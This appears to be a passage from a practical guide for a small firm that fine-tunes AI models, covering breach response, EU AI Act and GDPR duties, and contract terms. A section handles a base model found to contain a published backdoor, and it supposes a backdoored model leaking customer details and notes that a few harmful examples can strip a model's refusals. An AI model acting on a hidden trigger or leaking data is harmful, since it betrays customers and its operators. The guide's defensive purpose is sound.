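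A good notice makes the sixth step much easier. When OpenAI announced the Mixpanel breach, it stated that no chats, API requests, passwords or keys had leaked. Hugging Face published its first notice in July 2026 before it had finished assessing whether customer data was affected, and promised to contact any affected customers directly. A firm whose account is still in a former employee's name is likely to miss that message.

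The firm can fully replace only some of what it lost.

| Stolen item | What the firm can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Key or password | Revoke it and issue a new one | Anything the thief did or copied before then |
| Training conversations | Warn the customers concerned | The thief still has the text |
| Adapter | Train another for $7.50 | The stolen copy still works, and the thief can search it for training examples |
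| Invoices and contact details | Warn staff about fake invoices | The thief still has them |

A firm can replace a stolen key so that the old one stops working, but it can't do the same for a customer's description of her illness. It can still make some stolen text less useful. For example, if its staff confirm a caller's identity by asking for a name and an order number, anyone with the stolen conversations can now pass the check, so the firm should ask for something else.

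Replacing a key also doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to get in somewhere else. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models, and potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations. *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (Willing, 2026) reports a warning from the security company CloudSEK that stolen credentials could leave firms exposed long after the malicious packages were gone. The support firm should therefore check what each old key was used for in the weeks before the notice, and look for new accounts or keys that nobody at the firm created.

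### When the base model turns out to have a backdoor

Suppose researchers report that a base model the firm tuned nine months ago contains a backdoor, and they publish the trigger. The firm starts by comparing the affected revision and hashes with those in its records. If it recorded the revision as "unknown", it should assume the warning applies. The firm's merged and compressed copies of the model have different hashes from the maker's files, so it won't find them by searching for the published hash.

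If the model is affected, the firm takes it out of service and switches to the backup, after checking that the backup isn't built on the same base. It also withdraws any permissions the tuned model had and saves the weights, adapter and logs. The firm may need these files to find out what the model did, even though an employee might want to delete the dangerous ones.

Next, the firm searches old conversations for the trigger. The model has received 45,000 questions, at 5,000 a month. If the firm deletes conversations after 90 days, it can search only about 15,000 of them. If the trigger occurs in one question in 10,000, there is a 22% chance (0.9999¹⁵⁰⁰⁰) that none of those 15,000 contains it, and a 95% chance that at least one of the 30,000 deleted questions did. An empty search would therefore be weak evidence that the trigger never appeared.

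Where the trigger appeared, someone reads the model's reply and checks any action it took. The firm corrects wrong replies and replaces every key that the model or its machine could reach. If the model showed one customer's details to another, the firm also has a personal-data breach to handle.

The firm should replace both the base model and the adapter, because whoever planted one backdoor may have planted others. Since the firm knows the trigger, it could instead try to train the behaviour away, and earlier experiments suggest that this can work well, but it might miss any other backdoors. Retraining on a different base model would cost about $1,540, mostly in staff time, as calculated for a change of platform. Before retraining, the firm should use its source list to remove any examples that the backdoored model wrote.

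A developer can't withdraw replies that customers have already acted on, and it may never learn what happened in months for which it has no searchable records. It should report what it found to the platform and the hub so that other developers can check their copies.

### Whether fine-tuning makes the firm a model provider

European Union law places most duties for a general-purpose AI model on its provider, normally the company that develops it and releases it under its own name. A firm that modifies such a model can become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model.

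The support firm is far below the threshold, since its job takes 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth of the 7.2 × 10²³ needed to train the base model. The threshold is a third of the original computation, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which equals about 333,000 such jobs. If a developer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The lower figure equals about 46,000 of the firm's jobs and would cost about $91,000 at the H100 price and utilisation used earlier, so a small developer is unlikely to reach it by accident.

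The test's weakness is that a tiny amount of computation can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as Qi and colleagues showed with ten harmful examples. The Commission set the threshold relative to the computation used to train the original model so that it would treat large and small models equally, since training on the same data takes more computation on a larger model. That justifies using a ratio, but it doesn't show that a small amount of computation is harmless.

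The one-third threshold isn't final either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, but adds that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that the significance of a change must still be assessed case by case. A developer who deliberately removes a model's refusals and publishes the result might therefore be treated as a provider even below the threshold.

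Below the threshold, responsibility seems to stay with the original provider unless a company markets the modified model under its own name or trademark, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The support firm uses its model internally and has no reason to do that.

When a closed model is tuned through an API, it may be unclear who made the modification. The Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor, which suggests that the platform could sometimes count as the modifier. If the firm became a provider, its duties would cover only its own changes. It would have to document them, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data.

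The maker of a model must also give any firm that builds on it a description of the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. Makers of free and open-source models, which small developers tune most often, are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of the training data.

An open-weight model doesn't always qualify for the exemption. The Commission rules out licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does above 700 million a month. Even without the exemption, providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the documents may not exist yet.

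### Personal data and the 72-hour deadline

Data-protection law applies no matter how little computation the firm used. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the firm is normally the controller, because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. The platform is a processor, which handles the data on the firm's instructions. The two need a contract that covers security, subcontractors and the deletion or return of the data. If the platform uses the data to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use, and the firm needs a legal basis for sharing the data.

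After a breach, the processor has to tell the controller without undue delay. The controller has to notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. If the processor's email arrives at 4 p.m. on Friday, the deadline can be 4 p.m. on Monday, which leaves seven hours if an employee first reads the email at 9 a.m. that Monday. The controller can send what it knows and add the rest later. It has to keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

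These rules may become looser. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. That position would require a report to the regulator only when a high risk is likely, and would allow 96 hours to submit it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). But talks with the European Parliament begin only once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until a new law takes effect, the firm has to plan for the current 72-hour deadline and lower reporting threshold.

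Replacing names with labels such as CUSTOMER_NAME reduces the harm from a theft but may not end these duties. If the firm can match the labels to its customers, the conversations remain personal data for the firm. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that the same text may not be personal data for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But it groups processors with the controller, so this exception would not normally cover the platform, which is usually a processor.

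Firms outside the EU have similar duties under other laws. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and each US state has its own rules on notifying residents about data breaches.

### Duties that depend on how the firm uses the model

The EU's AI Act also regulates AI systems, the products and services built around models. A firm that builds such a system can have duties under the Act even if it isn't the model's provider. The dates below come from the amended law and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

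| Duty | When it would affect the support firm | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Help staff understand the AI they use | Now | Already in force |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | If the model answers customers directly | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content in a machine-readable way | If the firm provides a system that generates text, unless an exemption applies | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
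| Meet the high-risk rules for areas such as employment and education | If the firm uses the model to evaluate its staff, for example | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for safety parts of regulated products | Probably never | 2 August 2028 |

The firm could move into a high-risk area without changing any weights. For example, a manager might use the reply-drafting model to score support workers' own replies, then use the scores to decide on promotions. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidance treats worker evaluation as a high-risk use. It also assumes that a system includes high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude them. That's one reason for the "Use" line in the record, where the firm could add a ban on using the model to assess employees or job applicants. The firm would then need to enforce the ban.

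Dates in the record also matter because the European Union's 2026 amendments let a high-risk system that was lawfully in service before the deadline continue without the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Changing the base model might count as significant, and the firm would need to show when it did so. The staff-training duty is lighter, since the amended text doesn't require a particular level of knowledge. For ten people, an hour on how to check drafts and what never to paste into the model would be a sensible start.

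### What the contract leaves the firm to pay

Cloud contracts commonly exclude indirect losses, such as lost sales, and cap liability for other losses at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. That cap can be very low for a firm that uses the platform only for training. If the firm ran three jobs at $7.50 each in that period, it could claim no more than $22.50.

A modest breach could cost far more than the cap. Suppose the engineer spends 16 hours on it at $100 an hour, support staff spend 40 hours answering worried customers at $30 an hour, and a lawyer charges $4,000. The total is $6,800, about 300 times the cap. A firm that also rents an always-on H100 from Fireworks pays $69,120 a year, so the same clause would cover the loss, provided the contract doesn't exclude these costs and the firm can show that the platform was at fault.

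The liability cap applies only between the firm and the platform, so customers can still claim compensation under the GDPR from the firm, or from the platform if it broke its own duties as a processor. The firm has even less to claim over a free base model, because open-source licences usually supply the model "as is", without warranty.

NCSC-NZ recommends contracts that restrict the use of customers' data for training, grant audit rights, set continuity requirements and divide responsibilities clearly. A customer who spends $7.50 has no power to negotiate these terms, but it can compare platforms' standard terms. It should look for a separate, higher liability cap for data breaches and a deadline in hours for reporting them, because "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline. Cyber insurance may cover remaining losses, but the customer should check that the policy includes breaches at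 suppliers.

### What a ten-person firm can take from official guidance

Security agencies have written a lot of advice on these risks, much of it for larger organisations. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, among others, published a sheet on protecting AI data in May 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) describes the sheet's aim as keeping data used to build and run AI trustworthy and resistant to tampering. The NSA also endorsed the 2026 supply-chain guidance. The UK government published a voluntary code of practice in January 2025, and OWASP, which isn't an official body, maintains a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models.

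| Document | Main requests | Within the firm's reach | Mostly out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led data sheet, 2025 | Track data sources, verify and encrypt data, delete it securely | Source list, hashes, encrypted disks | Quantum-resistant signatures, a redesigned network |
| Supply-chain guidance, 2026 | AIBOM, register of approved models, quarantine for outside data, incident plan, supplier checks | One-page record, separate folder, the steps above | Audit rights, rebuilding a model from its components |
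| UK code, 2025 | Thirteen principles, from design to disposal | Named person in charge, documented data and prompts, deletion | Full threat modelling, specialist security testing |
| OWASP list, 2025 | Address ten risks, including supply chains and poisoning | Limited permissions, trusted sources, human approval | Regular attacks by a skilled test team |

Under the UK code, anyone who adapts a model is a developer, so the code covers the support firm even though the EU's one-third test doesn't. The supply-chain guidance is the best starting point for a small developer because it pairs each risk with a plain question to ask a supplier, such as how the supplier checks that a saved model is sound. The agencies accept that some measures won't suit everyone. They say, for example, that training several models and comparing them may be impractical when the risk is low. At $7.50 a job, though,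 the firm can afford to do this on a small scale.

NCSC-NZ lists pruning, compression and fine-tuning as ways to reduce the effect of some malicious changes to a model. But as described earlier, fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place, and fine-tuning or compression can activate one. A firm that follows this advice still has to test the resulting model.

### Whether platforms and hubs should do more

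If 10,000 Fireworks customers each spent four hours checking a base model at $100 an hour, they would spend $4 million in total, much of it on the same files. The platform could check 100 models, at four hours each, for $40,000. It also has information that no customer can get alone, such as which revision it loaded and who opened a stored file. For both reasons, the platform should have the duty to check.

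In the European Commission's example of how the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply, the provider of a model uploaded to someone else's repository is the developer who uploaded it, not the host. The host therefore doesn't take on the provider's duties merely by distributing the files.

Opponents of heavier duties can point out that a hub can't certify a model for something nobody knows how to test. Scanners find malicious code far more reliably than hidden behaviour, and a legal duty to keep out backdoored models might lead hubs to accept uploads only from large companies. Screening customers' training data also means inspecting private text, and it would miss attacks that use only harmless examples. If 10,000 customers each lost $6,800, compensating them would cost $68 million. A company with Fireworks' revenue might survive that, but many smaller platforms wouldn't, and customers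 would have fewer platforms to choose from.

These objections are strong against making platforms guarantee that a model is safe, but much weaker against duties that rely on what a platform already knows. A platform could show the revision and hash of every base model it offers, keep access logs that customers can download, and tell each customer within a fixed number of hours which of its files an intruder opened. A small developer can't produce any of that information itself. The developer would still be responsible for the conversations it chose to upload and for what it allowed the model to do.
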